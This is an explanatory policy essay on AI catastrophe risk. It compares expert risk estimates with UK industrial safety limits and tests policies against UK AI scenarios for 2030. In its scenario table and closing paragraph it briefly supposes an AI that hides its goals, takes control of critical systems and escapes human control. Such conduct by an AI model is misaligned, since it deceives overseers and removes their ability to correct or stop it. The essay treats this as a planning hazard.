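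The word "acceptable" is the weak point, because the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Developers write and justify their own criteria. Regulators can question them, but a company that wants to release a model has an interest in making them lenient. Judging one model at a time also misses the total risk. If ten developers each accepted a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%, which no developer would have accepted.

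### Would other industries tolerate a 10% chance?

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the online summary of the Delphi study, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks outside AI and would require action. The experts put 18 of the 24 AI risks at or above that level.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an accident at a single industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. A 10% chance in five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 100 times that limit. The Delphi study's catastrophe starts at a million deaths, and even its financial threshold, equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million per life, is far above 50.

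Another limit in the same document leads to the opposite conclusion. The regulator allows a member of the public at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If a catastrophe with a 2.1% annual chance killed a million of the world's 8 billion people at random, each person's annual risk would be about 1 in 380,000, well within the limit. The risk would reach the limit only if the catastrophe killed about 38 million people. However, a site has to meet both limits.

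The comparison with a factory is somewhat unfair to AI, because the Delphi figure covers a whole technology and the limit applies to a single site. If Britain had 1,000 sites exactly at the 0.02% annual limit, the chance of at least one accident with 50 deaths would be about 63% in five years, even though every site complied. Dividing the AI risk among ten leading developers gives each about 0.2% a year, which is still ten times the limit, and the accident would be at least 20,000 times as deadly.

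AI resembles a chemical plant more closely than it resembles road traffic or natural pandemics, two very large risks that people accept. Identifiable companies create the risk from AI, and most of the people exposed to it have no say. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, which would pass the study's threshold for deaths every year, but most drivers choose to drive. The UK register gives a future pandemic a 5–25% chance in five years. Nobody calls that a breach of a limit, but there is no company behind natural pandemics that could be told to stop.

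The largest doubt is about the 10%, which summarizes what experts believe, whereas a factory's figure usually comes from an engineering analysis of how its parts fail. Even so, the experts' estimate would have to be 100 times too high for the true risk to meet a limit designed for 50 deaths. The forecasting tournaments' highest estimate for a disaster with 800 million deaths was 0.35% by 2030, or about 0.04% a year over eight years, which is still twice the limit. Their lowest estimate, 0.01%, would meet the limit.

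The argument therefore holds for anyone who accepts even a small part of the experts' estimates, and it implies more than the stronger mitigations, enforceable rules and international coordination that MIT recommends. A regulator who found a chemical plant at 100 times the limit would normally close it until the owner fixed the problem. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave every AI risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, or about 1% a year, which is 50 times the limit. Anyone who applies the factory standard consistently has to consider pausing the most dangerous work, or explain why AI's benefits justify an exception.

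### Testing policies without a ranking

Officials can also compare policies without deciding how likely each threat is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for UK policymakers and deliberately gives no probabilities. The futures differ in how capable AI is, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how well countries cooperate. The scenarios assume no action by the UK government, so a department can add its own policy to each one and ask what would happen.

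We can use the table to assess two hypothetical policies. The first requires leading AI developers to check who their customers are. The second requires hospitals and waterworks to be able to run for two weeks without the power grid or the internet.

| Scenario for 2030 | Customer checks | Offline backups |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn: progress slows and defences mostly keep up | Help a little | Seldom needed |
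| Open Frontier: freely available models nearly match the best | Fail, because attackers can download a model | Help a lot |
| Augmented Growth: AI is very capable and allies share safety standards | Help | Seldom needed |
| Transformation Economy: AI displaces many workers and most profits go abroad | Help, if foreign developers comply | Help, if enough staff can still run things by hand |
| Take-Off: AI outperforms experts, hides its goals and has significant control of critical systems | Fail, because the attacker is the AI system itself | Help for a while |

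The entries are rough judgements, but they show that customer checks depend on attackers having no good alternative. A department could introduce the checks anyway, track how far freely available models lag behind the best ones, and agree in advance to move money into backups if the gap closes. The backups also have a weakness, since a waterworks that has replaced its engineers with AI may have nobody who can open the valves.

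Customer checks fail in two of the five scenarios, but this does not mean they have a 40% chance of failing. For the original 2023 set, the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, removed the implausible ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. Experts who choose scenarios for variety will include unlikely ones. The scenarios can also overlap, or one can turn into another, so dividing 100% among them would make little sense.

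Officials who can afford only one policy do have to consider probability, but a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose customer checks would save 100 lives if they worked and none if they failed, while backups costing the same would save 60 lives whatever happens. The checks are better if their chance of failing is below 40%. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 10% or 25% can still agree on the policy. If they think it is close to 40%, they know to study that chance next.

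A scenario can also cover a danger that has no row in the table. Humans losing control of AI is central to the Take-Off scenario but missing from the UK's lists of acute and chronic risks. A department can use that scenario to find out which of its services would stop if it had to disconnect its AI systems for a month, before anyone agrees on a score for the risk.
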